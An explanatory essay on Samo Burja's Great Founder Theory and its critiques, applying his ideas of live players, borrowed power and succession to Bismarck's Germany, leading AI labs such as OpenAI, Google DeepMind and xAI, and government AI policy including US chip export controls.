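# Samo Burja's Great Founder Theory and its application to AI companies and governments

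## Burja's theory and his argument from history

Great Founder Theory is the Slovenian political analyst Samo Burja's account of how societies rise and decline. Its central claim is that history is shaped mainly by the few people who design institutions that work. Burja argues that most organisations do not do what they are supposed to do. He holds that the exceptions owe their success to an unusually skilled founder, and that they tend to fail once the founder has gone because few successors get both the founder's power and ability. Burja and his colleagues apply the theory to present-day governments and companies, including AI developers, mainly by asking who can still do something new.

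Burja founded Bismarck Analysis, a consulting firm that studies political and institutional power and publishes Bismarck Brief, a newsletter that profiles organisations and the people who run them. According to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, he is also a research fellow at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, and at the Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies. He is not an academic historian, and he developed the theory in essays on his own site and on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI.

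He then gathered the essays into a book manuscript, *Great Founder Theory* (Burja, 2018). The August draft, numbered 1.43, consists of a set of key concepts, a core theory and two supplementary essays. The chapter that gives the book its name is about six pages long, while the chapters on empires and the competition for power take up more than thirty. A revised version followed in 2020 and is free to read on his website.

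### Why working institutions are rare

Burja begins the manuscript by defining a theory of history as any general explanation of how things happen. He says everybody has one, usually without knowing it. His example is the American presidential election of 2008. Some journalists credited Barack Obama's campaign, others the damage George W. Bush had done to his party, and others a broad cultural shift. Each explanation revealed what its author thought drove events. Burja thinks this matters in practice because people who believe that individuals can move history are more inclined to try. He considers the full truth too complicated to use, so he looks for a simpler theory, starting from the assumption that a small number of factors have disproportionately large effects.

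Anyone who starts from that assumption will find a few causes behind everything, and part of what Burja's critics dispute is whether history is really so lopsided. But the assumption doesn't determine which causes those are, and Burja could have settled on climate or geography instead of institutions and the people who build them.

Burja uses "institution" to mean a body of people whose work fits together through settled roles and procedures, such as a company, ministry, church or army. A functional institution is one that does what it is supposed to do. In his essay *Functional Institutions are the Exception*, Burja argues that within any type of institution, a few organisations outperform the others by orders of magnitude. He says the institutions people see around them work well enough to persist because selection has removed the worst, so their survival is not evidence that people are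 good at making institutions work. He adds that repairing a broken institution is much harder than building a sound one, which is why he is more interested in founders than in reformers.

According to Burja, institutions work because of social technology, his term for a designed and teachable way of coordinating people, such as a court procedure or a company structure. These designs have many parts that depend on one another, and organisations copy them poorly. If each copy loses much of the original, he reasons, trial and error cannot build up anything complex. He therefore rejects the idea that good institutions come from competition, in which firms and states try things, the failures disappear, and working forms accumulate as they do in biology.

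The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same argument a decade earlier with the mathematics attached. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, started from Price's equation, a basic result in evolutionary biology:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Relative fitness is the number of offspring an entity leaves compared with the average. Careful accounting spreads if firms that practice it leave more descendants and those descendants inherit it. DNA is inherited reliably, with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can therefore stay intact for the 768 generations it needs to spread, and a second gene that depends on it can then arise. A spin-off company inherits some of its parent's habits but not its chief executive. If each spin-off keeps half of what set its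 parent apart, only about 6% remains after four generations, which leaves almost nothing for selection to build on.

Yudkowsky grants that incompetent companies go bankrupt, but he argues that bankruptcy supplies only a handful of bits of information, while a complex company structure takes hundreds of bits to specify. So human intelligence, he concludes, must have supplied the rest.

This argument is weakest on copying between rivals. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that firms do not need offspring if competitors can adopt their good ideas. Another commenter replied with the example of statistical quality control, which W. Edwards Deming and others urged on American manufacturers from the 1930s to the mid-1980s. Few companies had adopted it even after 1987, when the US government created the Baldrige award for quality. But Japanese manufacturers adopted Deming's methods within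 a few years of his 1950 lectures there. How faithfully organisations copy each other seems to vary a lot with their surroundings, while Burja's argument depends on fidelity being low nearly everywhere.

It is also hard to separate design from growth. Henry II made juries and travelling royal judges a regular part of English justice in the twelfth century, and some eight centuries of judgments then changed almost everything about how the courts worked. This history can be cited as evidence for either a founder or slow accumulation.

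In Burja's account, most institutions are mediocre because they are imitations. Once a founder has built something that works, others copy what they can see of it, such as job titles, departments and ceremonies, but seldom understand what each part was for. A society can run tolerably on such copies while a few originals do much of the work. The originals decay even without an enemy, because their procedures have to change with circumstances and the person who understood the reasons for them has usually left. Burja's account of bureaucracies starts from the same point.

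### Live and dead players

Burja sorts people and groups by whether they can still adapt. A live player is a person or tightly coordinated group able to do things it has not done before. A dead player can only follow a script, however large or rich it is. Neither term implies merit or success, so a live player can be small, wicked or about to lose.

Outsiders have to judge from signs whether a player is live or dead. The best sign of a live player is a new kind of action that works, especially in a field where the player had no routine to follow. A dead player responds to changed conditions in the same way as before. Burja also looks for tight coordination, which shows in how quickly and coherently a group responds to a surprise, because people who must bargain over every step end up doing what they already know. Finally, he looks for skill that is still in use and still growing, because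 someone in the group has to understand the work well enough to produce new answers.

None of these signs is conclusive. A move that looks new may come from a script the observer never saw, and a live player whose routine is working has no reason to leave it. The labels are therefore easiest to apply after the outcome is known, which is a recurring criticism of them.

A player can be dead for decades without much harm to itself. It may hold land, money, legal privileges or a famous name, and keeping these takes little new thought. A live player probably wrote its script, for conditions that may last a long time. If its rivals are dead too, nobody tests it. It gets into trouble when conditions change or a live opponent appears, and by then it may have lost whoever could have written a new script.

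### The succession problem

Two further ideas explain why live players so often leave dead ones behind. The first is the distinction between owned power, which is hard for others to take away, and borrowed power, which whoever granted it can withdraw. A king whose army obeys him personally owns his power, while a minister he can dismiss has only borrowed power, even if the minister runs the country. Most positions fall somewhere in between. A founder who relies on borrowed power may lose the institution before it is finished, and will have little say over who takes it over.

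The second idea is the tradition of knowledge, a body of skill passed from person to person. It can die even if its texts survive, so the texts are poor evidence that anyone still has the skill. Written instructions leave out much of what a practitioner knows, including when to ignore the instructions. Students can keep reading the books and repeating the phrases long after the last person who could do or extend the work has died.

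The succession problem is that a founder has to hand on both control of the institution (power succession) and the ability to run it (skill succession). Either can fail without the other. Hereditary monarchy settles who takes control but leaves ability to chance, and an heir without skill can only follow established procedures. A great teacher may train brilliant pupils who never get the power to make decisions. The two tasks also conflict, because a founder who trains an able deputy and gives that deputy real power has created a rival.

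### Bismarck's Germany

Otto von Bismarck, after whom Burja's firm is named, is a clear example of both a live player and a founder in Burja's terms. He became head of the Prussian government in 1862, led it through wars with Denmark, Austria and France, and in 1871 joined the German states into an empire under a constitution he had largely designed. He kept doing new things for two decades. Abroad, he built alliances to keep France isolated. At home, he introduced compulsory national insurance against sickness (1883), accidents (1884) and old age (1889), which no country had done before.

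Bismarck's power, however, was borrowed, because under the constitution the emperor appointed the chancellor and could dismiss him. This suited Bismarck under Wilhelm I, who nearly always gave way to him. Wilhelm I died in March 1888, his son reigned for 99 days, and his grandson, Wilhelm II, then came to the throne at 29 with ideas of his own. In March 1890 Wilhelm II forced Bismarck to resign.

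Germany lost Bismarck's diplomatic skill too. His son Herbert, who had run foreign affairs since 1886 and was the closest to a trained successor, resigned with him. The new chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, was a general with little experience of diplomacy. Within weeks he had to decide whether to renew the Reinsurance Treaty, a secret agreement of 1887 in which Germany and Russia promised each other neutrality in most wars. The Russians wanted to renew it, but officials in Berlin thought it clashed with Germany's promises to Austria, and Caprivi let it lapse. He reportedly said that Bismarck could juggle five glass balls, while he himself could manage two. By 1894 Russia and France had formed an alliance, which Bismarck had spent twenty years preventing.

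So legal control passed on smoothly but the ability to use it did not, and Bismarck could not choose his successor because his power was borrowed. The case illustrates the theory very well, but it is mixed evidence for it, partly because some of the later failure began with Bismarck's own policies. He took Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871, which left the French with a lasting grievance, and in 1887 he barred the German central bank from accepting Russian bonds as collateral, which drove Russian borrowers to Paris. His insurance system, meanwhile, outlived him, the monarchy and two world wars, and its descendants still pay German medical bills and pensions. Later live players may have kept repairing it, but somebody would have to identify them. Otherwise, the system is an example of an institution that kept working without its founder or an heir to his skill.

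ACOUP's *Gap Week* (2026), a post on a military history blog, recommends an essay by Kiran Pfitzner that treats Kaiser Wilhelm II as a case study in the historical importance of incompetence, and offers a "mediocre man" theory of history. Wilhelm II founded nothing of note, and if his choices still mattered enormously, then individuals can steer history from inherited positions and through incompetence. This supports Burja against the view that individuals make no difference, but weakens his claim that the individuals who matter are mainly gifted founders.

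### Structural forces and great men

A structural historian would give individuals a much smaller role in German unification, arguing that railways, coal, a customs union and rising nationalism were pulling the German states together, and that if Bismarck had died in 1861, somebody else would have presided over much the same result. Historians have barely discussed Burja's manuscript, so this objection has to be drawn from debates about other books. In *Resetting History's Dial* (2022), Walter Scheidel, a historian at Stanford, made a version of it against David Graeber and David Wengrow, whose history of early societies stresses how freely people have chosen their own arrangements. He faulted them for an excessively idealist view of how history moves, which he said left them unable to account for the broad trajectories of human development.

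Burja's theory also centres on choice, so it has the same difficulty. Kings, taxes and monumental temples appeared in both Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica, which had no contact with each other. A theory based on individual founders has trouble explaining this convergence unless it allows that conditions narrowly limit what founders can create.

Burja answers in Palladium's *Digital Salon with Samo Burja* (2020) that structural theories often miss "a sense of human choice and construction". Someone has to build an institution, and could have built it differently. But in the same conversation he said that what matters most is often "a resource base that the founders can command", a remark that Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Samo Burja* reproduces. This concedes a lot to structural theories, because if access to resources decides who gets to found anything, then structure determines who the candidates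 are, and the founder's skill explains only the differences among them.

Much then depends on how replaceable a founder is. Without Einstein, physicists would probably have reached relativity anyway, perhaps some years later, because it describes how nature works and others were close to finding it. Nothing similar guaranteed that someone else would start Christianity or Islam. A biological argument gives Burja more support. If a couple conceives an hour later, a different sperm almost certainly reaches the egg, and the child is in effect a sibling of the one who would have been born, and siblings differ a good deal. Even if the Mongols would have expanded under any leader, a brother in Genghis Khan's place would have attacked different cities in a different order. That would have changed who met whom across Asia and when they had children, and those children would have caused further changes.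 After enough generations, entirely different people would have been born.

The argument works well against anyone who thinks the details of history were fixed in advance. It supports Burja's theory less than it first appears to, because it implies that anyone, even Genghis Khan's groom, could have changed the course of history, and it gives no special role to skill or institutions.

Burja's theory differs from the "great man" history of Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian essayist who told the past as the deeds of heroes, though readers have often taken it for a revival of that approach. Historians mostly hold Carlyle's approach in low regard, and ACOUP mentions in passing that a full take-down of it is overdue. Burja's founders matter through the institutions and social technologies they leave behind, so an obscure administrator whose procedures spread across a continent may matter far more than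 a conqueror whose empire dissolves at his death. This mechanism, which Carlyle lacked, also implies that a founder's influence should fade when succession fails and nobody has made a decent copy of what the founder built.

The change leaves some awkward cases, and Burja's own rule is that "theory-threatening anomalies have to be resolved, not rationalized." Gauss and Gödel transformed mathematics and logic without founding an institution to do it. The Buddha and Jesus seem to have cared less about organisation than their followers did. One could credit the monastic order and Paul instead, but if the credit always goes to whoever did the organising, no case could count against the theory. It seems more natural to say that Christianity needed both Jesus and Paul, and that there is no good answer to which of them was the founder. Among modern organisations, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion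 programme under Admiral Hyman Rickover fits the theory well. Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, which invented the transistor, is a much more doubtful fit.

### Reasoning from survivors

It is easy to accept that great founders can have large effects, but the claim that they are the main thing shaping history is comparative and needs more than a list of cases that fit. The closest thing to a review of Burja's argument is a LessWrong reader's assessment of his essay *Functional Institutions are the Exception*. The reader liked the essay and agreed with much of it, but complained that it made many bold claims in quick succession, supported mostly by anecdotes and simple models, in a style that sounded "ambitious and wise". Another reader said the essay had far too few examples, both for and against.

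Burja accepted part of this. He replied that the essay was compressed and that its evidence lay in the pieces and books it linked to, which he called necessary reading. He still defended the style, arguing that the best proof is the simplest valid one and that academic writing has gone too far in displaying diligence, which any student knows how to fake. He has a point about footnotes, but the comparison with proof does not hold up. A reader can check a proof from the page alone, whereas a generalisation about history depends on the writer's choice of cases, which a minimal style hides.

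The omissions matter because famous founders are survivors. If a thousand equally bold people each found an institution and ten succeed by luck, a historian who studies only those ten will find boldness every time, even though only one in a hundred bold founders succeeded. To learn whether boldness helps, the historian would also need to study the 990 failures and the institutions that succeeded without a bold founder. Burja recognizes this effect in institutions, saying that the ones we see are there because selection removed the rest, but the same selection applies to founders.

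Yudkowsky's way of counting in bits shows roughly how much luck can explain. Picking the one survivor out of a thousand is worth about ten bits, which is enough to account for a founder who got ten yes-or-no decisions right by chance, but not for a design with a hundred parts that all have to fit. Burja's argument is therefore stronger when he can point to an intricate design whose workings anyone can inspect than when he can point only to a daring decision that paid off. Bismarck's insurance laws are the first kind of evidence. His war with Austria in 1866 is closer to the second, because the outcome of the deciding battle, at Königgrätz, was uncertain until a second Prussian army arrived. If that army had come too late, Bismarck might now be an example of a reckless minister.

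## Case readings of AI companies, their leaders and their successors

AI companies are a harder test of Burja's ideas than Bismarck is, because Burja had to choose whom to back before knowing the outcome. He did so most fully in 2024 in *AI Live Players*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast hosted by the AI entrepreneur Nathan Labenz. Burja argued that people overrate computing power and underrate scientists. He said he would keep a chart of who had the most chips but bet on the company with the best AI scientists.

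### Betting on scientists

Burja's reason is that AI has little theory behind it. Engineers who built supersonic aircraft worked from physics that was 80 or 90% settled. Nobody has a comparable theory of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, so he regards each big training run as an experiment, more like operating a particle collider than launching an app. A company with more money can run more experiments, but it still needs someone who knows which ones are worth running.

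Burja used "scientist" to mean someone with great ability and curiosity, rather than a software engineer, who is not easily swayed by marketing or social pressure. This independence matters because commerce rewards promoting the current approach, while science depends on attacking it. His examples were Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the lab that became Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, who he said had an almost religious air when talking about his models. He thought fear of AI was a worse motive than curiosity, and that fear produces good engineers but middling scientists.

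Burja also said that anyone who tried could list about 90% of the people likely to overturn the current approach and count how many worked at each company. His bet is hard to score because he did not give such a list. Without one, people can say afterwards that whichever lab came out ahead had the best scientists.

Burja thinks ChatGPT's success broke up OpenAI's "dream team" of researchers, which he called his spiciest claim. Before the release, OpenAI had given the best researchers it could find something like academic tenure, and people made fun of the company for publishing papers instead of releasing products. He said ChatGPT could have failed if two or three design decisions had been different, and that theory would now be further along if it had.

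The dates do not fit this very well. Of the two departures Burja mentions, only Sutskever's, in 2024, came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with other former OpenAI staff. Commercial pressure may still have been the cause, because OpenAI took its first investment from Microsoft in 2019 and began selling access to its models in 2020. But in that case ChatGPT at most hastened a break-up already under way.

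Events since 2024 give the bet some support. Elon Musk's xAI built a huge data centre, Colossus 1. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, xAI kept losing key staff, could not make use of the data centre, and is handing it to Anthropic. Google has designed its own AI chips for a decade, yet *The Warring States Period*, a 2026 essay on the leading labs, describes it as unable to keep up with model launches by Anthropic and OpenAI. That lag may have been short, as Google has since released Gemini 4.

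The Colossus deal is also evidence against Burja's view. Anthropic had the scientists and still wanted the chips, which suggests that talent and computing power are more like complements than substitutes.

Meta poses a different problem for Burja. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg hired researchers on pay packages comparable to those of star athletes, but in August 2026 an employee quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) said the company still felt behind the frontier labs. If having the best scientists were enough, Meta should have been able to catch up by hiring them. Great Founder Theory accounts for this better than the betting rule does, because it attributes success to how an institution fits people together, which a company cannot acquire by hiring people one at a time.

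Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 to do research without the distraction of products, is the purest test of the rule. It has raised about $3 billion. SSI is not among the companies with the strongest public models, but it was not set up to sell any, so its record is not yet much evidence for or against the rule.

Burja also predicted that most AI companies would fold within a few years, leaving Google and the firms backed by Microsoft or Amazon. Labenz replied that this was already close to the consensus and named five leading companies, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top, followed by Meta and Musk's companies. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes the field narrowing to the same five, but then describes a new group of entrants, including SSI, Thinking Machines and China's DeepSeek,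 that claimed to compete on talent instead of scale. The investor Tunguz (2026) lists new models from both Thinking Machines and DeepSeek. Burja was right about who would stay in front but seems to have underestimated how many others could raise money and keep going. Settling whether "most" have folded would require counting all the start-ups, including those that larger companies absorbed for their staff.

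### Scaling, agents and automated research

Burja was sceptical of scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as developers add computing power and data. He said in 2024 that models had already departed from these laws many times, that more computing power was no longer bringing huge gains, and that a scientific barrier could appear at any point. He also expected new designs to improve on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

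The warning about barriers only describes what might happen, so it cannot be wrong. The claim that the gains had already faded was firmer, and later progress counts against it. Even Sutskever does not go that far. He called for a return to fundamental research in November 2025, but then clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, although "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is much more confident. He says in a 2026 interview, Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. His company sells such models, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but their progress since 2024 supports him. Burja was slightly closer to right about architecture. Tunguz notes that the Chinese developer of the Kimi models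 has released a new form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate words to one another, though this changes only one part of the transformer.

Burja's remarks about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were a fair description of the technology in 2024. He said that transformers, when run in a loop, "melt down into incoherence" and do not pursue goals, and that people could use an AI assistant like a scheduling link but not like a human assistant. He left open whether fixing this would take a small tweak or a very different process. By January 2026, Labenz had used AI to write three apps as Christmas presents for his family. Citing one benchmark, he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *AMA Part 1* (2026) that the newest models were beating people at a clear majority of software engineering tasks. This progress did not require giving up on language models. Burja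 also offered to bet that superintelligence was more than five years away. The five years end in 2029, and the bet looks much riskier now than when he offered it.

If AI can do research, progress may not depend on rare scientists for much longer. But writing software is engineering, not science in Burja's sense. In 2024 he complained that AI gave him the consensus of a field, while his work consists of finding where the consensus is wrong. A scientist who wants to overturn the current approach to AI also has to find where the consensus is wrong, and a model can be excellent at coding without being able to do that.

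If AI takes over coding before it can choose research ideas, the best scientists will probably become more valuable for a time, because each can direct far more work. But computing power, which Burja wanted to value less, will also become more valuable, because AI agents need chips to run on. If models also learn to choose the ideas, Burja's reason for betting on scientists no longer holds.

### What other writers mean by a live player

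Labenz regularly uses Burja's term "live player", though in a different sense. In his January episode of The Cognitive Revolution he names four live players: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He puts Google first mainly because of its resources. It makes about a billion dollars a week in profit, designs its own chips and has billions of users, so it can afford failed training runs and research that leads nowhere. A rich dead player could also have most of the advantages he lists, though he does credit Google with the deepest bench of researchers, which is closer to what Burja looks for.

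The difference is clearest in what Labenz says about OpenAI. He suspects the company of tying its finances to those of so many other companies that the government would have to rescue it, and says it could then remain a live player because it was too big to fail. In Burja's terms, an organisation that survives only because its collapse would do too much damage to others has not shown that it can do anything new.

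Labenz is in effect ranking competitors, and such rankings change quickly. In January he said that if one company had to win, he would pick Google. Later that year, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!*, he and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed why Anthropic might be slightly ahead. Burja's label is meant to identify a lasting capacity, so a few months of good or bad model releases should not change whether it applies to a company.

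### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it had full legal authority to dismiss him. Altman had no shares in OpenAI, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had no seat on the board. Sutskever and three directors from outside the company made the decision.

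The directors lost within five days. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, they failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed. About 700 of some 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The programmer Simon Willison remarked that the letter weakened the idea of OpenAI's staff as "plucky independents" keeping AI out of corporate hands (Willison (2023), in *I’m on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*). Altman returned with a new board that kept only one of the four directors.

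Burja only alludes to this in the 2024 interview, as corporate drama that came from setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit, but his distinction between owned and borrowed power fits it well. Formally, Altman was in Bismarck's position, since someone else could dismiss him at will. Wilhelm II's dismissal of Bismarck held because the army and the civil service kept obeying the emperor. OpenAI's board could keep the company's name and legal rights, but the people who knew how to build the models were ready to leave for Microsoft. Burja states the general principle, "Law has to be backed by power", in a passage about governments in the same interview.

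But Altman's power came from the employees and Microsoft, who could have withdrawn it, so he can't be said to have owned it. They also had motives besides loyalty. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Perhaps both sides were relying on borrowed power, and the people Altman relied on stood by him. The four directors knew the company well and evidently expected to win, which suggests that owned and borrowed power are hard to tell apart before someone tests them.

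### Who could take over

OpenAI's formal arrangements have changed less than this history might suggest. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, and the directors can still dismiss Altman. It is unclear whether they would be willing to after his dismissal and return in 2023.

Altman described his succession plan to Forbes early in 2026. According to Stellar Moments, a site that summarises interviews, he means to hand the management of OpenAI to an AI model eventually, and the interviewer thought he was "dead serious". *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) links the plan to his belief in how far AI could go. In Burja's terms, the plan would avoid much of the problem of skill succession, because engineers can copy a model exactly but can't copy a chief executive.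 Power succession would be stranger, because the model's authority would be borrowed from whoever could retrain it or switch it off.

Meanwhile, OpenAI keeps losing people who might have carried on its research tradition. Its head of research left in January 2026, and Labenz contrasted the company's long list of departures with Anthropic's success in keeping staff. Anthropic looks better placed to pass on skill, both because of this retention and because several of its founders had already worked together at OpenAI. As for control, Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can gain the right to elect a majority of the board. The board can remove Amodei. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, so the trust's power is partly borrowed as well.

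Google DeepMind is the only one of these labs to have changed leaders in 2026. In August Hassabis handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer. *What Just Happened at Google DeepMind?*, in TBPN's OpenAI-owned newsletter, reports that Hassabis became chairman of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In a message quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture".

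This looks about as good as a company could hope for as a succession of skill. Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years, and 9to5Google (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, crediting him with starting its deep learning team and leading work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play video games. He had also been gaining authority for some time. Reuters (2025) reported that in June 2025 Pichai made him Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, while he kept his old job under Hassabis. Burja's theory treats an able deputy with real power as a potential rival to the founder, and in this case the deputy's power came from Pichai, who was Hassabis's boss.

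That is possible because Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and has run it on borrowed power ever since. Nothing public shows that Pichai pushed him out, but the handover came at a bad time. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that several top researchers, including Gemini's co-lead, had left for competing labs. On the same day as the handover, Google announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to found a company with three colleagues. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected. Even so, one well-trained successor does not make up for the loss of so many people who knew how the work was done, and it will take a few more generations of Gemini to show how much of that knowledge Google lost.

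Pichai is an employee too. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in Alphabet through shares with extra voting rights, so they could replace him. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Fortune's account of an interview with Hassabis, reports that Google had once risked being seen as a "sleeping giant". If Google has since become more competitive, it is hard to tell from outside whether the credit belongs to Hassabis, to Pichai or to the founders, who never gave up control.

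Musk's position is the simplest because in practice nobody can remove him. SpaceX, where he has long held most of the votes, took over xAI in February 2026. Senior staff departures are therefore a greater worry at xAI than at the other labs. Musk can choose any successor he likes, but the departures leave him fewer candidates who know how to do the work.

### Founders nobody can remove

Burja's theory favours founders who own their power. Many people who worry about AI draw the opposite lesson from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, presents the dismissal as a public test of OpenAI's checks on power. If a board with undisputed legal authority could not remove a chief executive it distrusted, those checks were weaker than the company had led people to believe. When the New Yorker asked in April 2026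 whether Altman could be trusted, Mowshowitz answered with a flat no in *OpenAI #16*. Others think far better of Altman, but the problem remains whoever is right about him. If nobody can remove a founder, there is no way to correct them when they are wrong, and a serious mistake by an AI company could hurt many people who never dealt with it.

Burja recognizes this danger in governments. In the 2024 interview he asked who would restrain AI companies and the state if they drew closer, and he mocked the idea of a "benevolent dictator of AI". He did not explain how anyone should restrain a founder who owns his power. He could reply that removing a founder only passes control to someone else, quite possibly a committee that can only follow the old script.

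But the leading labs offer little sign that a founder needs to be irremovable. Musk and Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes at Meta, are the AI founders who are hardest to remove. By August 2026 both had made enough progress that Axios described it as a comeback for each. Yet a fund manager it quoted would not say that either had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose boards can dismiss their chief executives.

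## Case readings of states and regulators

Governments act on AI mostly through agencies whose staff follow rules. Burja expects little of such agencies when something new happens, though his manuscript's chapter on bureaucracy is less hostile to them than that might suggest.

### What bureaucracies are for

Burja defines a bureaucracy as an automated system of people that somebody built to reach a goal. Its purpose is to save a competent person's time. Someone with more work than they can do, and no deputy both able and trustworthy enough to take it on, breaks the work into procedures that ordinary staff can follow. The procedures make up for missing skill and stop officials from pursuing their own aims. Officials therefore hold only borrowed power, and the ban on improvising, which infuriates outsiders, is deliberate.

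Burja calls a bureaucracy "owned" if somebody can still reshape it and "abandoned" if nobody can. The owner is usually the creator, who knows why each procedure exists. Successors can become owners by learning this, but those who don't are just more bureaucrats, whatever their title. In an abandoned bureaucracy, nobody knows which procedures can safely be removed. Staff who earn their pay by following a procedure will keep following it long after it stops being useful.

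Robert Moses, who built many of New York's bridges, highways and parks between the 1920s and the 1960s, owned his power about as completely as anyone in American government has. He drafted the laws that set up his public authorities and wrote their powers into contracts with bondholders, which legislators could not easily undo.

Few agencies start this way. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that constraints imposed from outside shape American agencies more than their tasks do. Legislators, courts and interest groups each add requirements, often to block one another. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled from 22 existing bodies in 2002, fits Wilson's description much better than Burja's. If Burja called such agencies abandoned from the start, the label would cover most of government and would not help predict which agencies will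 fail.

### Advice to a president

Burja applied these ideas to AI in his 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, where he said that the first misaligned artificial intelligence "was arguably bureaucracy". Labenz had asked him about a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to deny China chips, bring the AI companies under the protection of the security services, and use its lead to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The United States would then offer China a share of the benefits.

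Burja thought China would not believe the offer. On alignment he asked, "who is we?" He wanted to know which forces inside the US government would produce an accurate scientific understanding of the problem, and then rational decisions by committee. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to test leading models, suggests that a state can at least hire people who understand the subject. But the institute only advises, so it does not show that a government would make rational decisions based on that understanding.

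He was just as doubtful about secret projects. He said the government of the 1940s could run one, but today classification would mostly hide waste from oversight. He would let intelligence agencies keep their own uses of AI secret and pass everything else to American companies, even if that helped China catch up three or four years later. He also feared that treating AI as a weapon would lead generals to ask for systems trained to win conflicts, which he considered the worst version of the technology to build first.

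He instead proposed an AI agency modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research funder. He wanted no more than half its staff to share any one ideology, whether they were effective altruists, many of whom work on AI risk, or the accelerationists who oppose them. He said that people in the field are pursuing their own "end of the world cosmologies", and that a utilitarian who cares about the whole future is only incidentally loyal to the United States.

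Burja's proposal for a new agency fits his view that founding is easier than repair. It fits less well with his low opinion of copies, since the US government has already copied DARPA for intelligence (2006), energy (2007) and health (2022). He said the founders would need to understand how DARPA works, but he did not say who they might be.

Burja wanted a special economic zone for chip factories, perhaps in a port city or in Virginia, where the federal government would remove regulations and buy much of the output. He argued that the market would not build these factories on its own, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC faced unit costs about 50% higher in America. He also blamed building codes for delays at TSMC's Arizona plant. That plant began volume production in late 2024 with a large federal subsidy but no special zone. The obstacles were therefore less absolute than he suggested,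 although TSMC still makes its most advanced chips in Taiwan.

Burja's reading of France puts the most weight on one person, President Emmanuel Macron. He said that Macron was personally convinced of AI's importance, knew people in Silicon Valley, and had French diplomats argue against regulation that Germans and Belgians favoured. Burja also said he had become more pessimistic about Europe "after Macron stepped down", but Macron remained president after his coalition lost the parliamentary election of July 2024. Germany also resisted some regulation, joining France and Italy in November 2023 in opposing binding rules for the most general AI models. Both France and Germany had young companies building such models to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, so national interest explains French policy about as well as Macron's convictions do. A better test of the two explanations will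 come after the presidential election of 2027, when somebody else inherits the policy.

### The chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Nvidia responded by making weaker versions that it could legally sell there. Burja argued that this was a subsidy to Chinese chipmakers, who now only had to beat the weaker versions to win customers in a huge home market. He added that the ban gave Beijing a reason to make domestic chip production a national priority. He thought a ban in 2010 might have kept China from developing advanced chips, but that by 2022 it was "too little, too late".

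Sales figures since then support him. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The brokerage Bernstein put its share at about 40% in 2025, the same as the Chinese company Huawei's, and forecast 8% for Nvidia and roughly 50% for Huawei in 2026. Another estimate gives Nvidia 55% in 2025, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but its share has clearly fallen. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes much the same argument as Burja, that denying China American chips pushes it to build its own.

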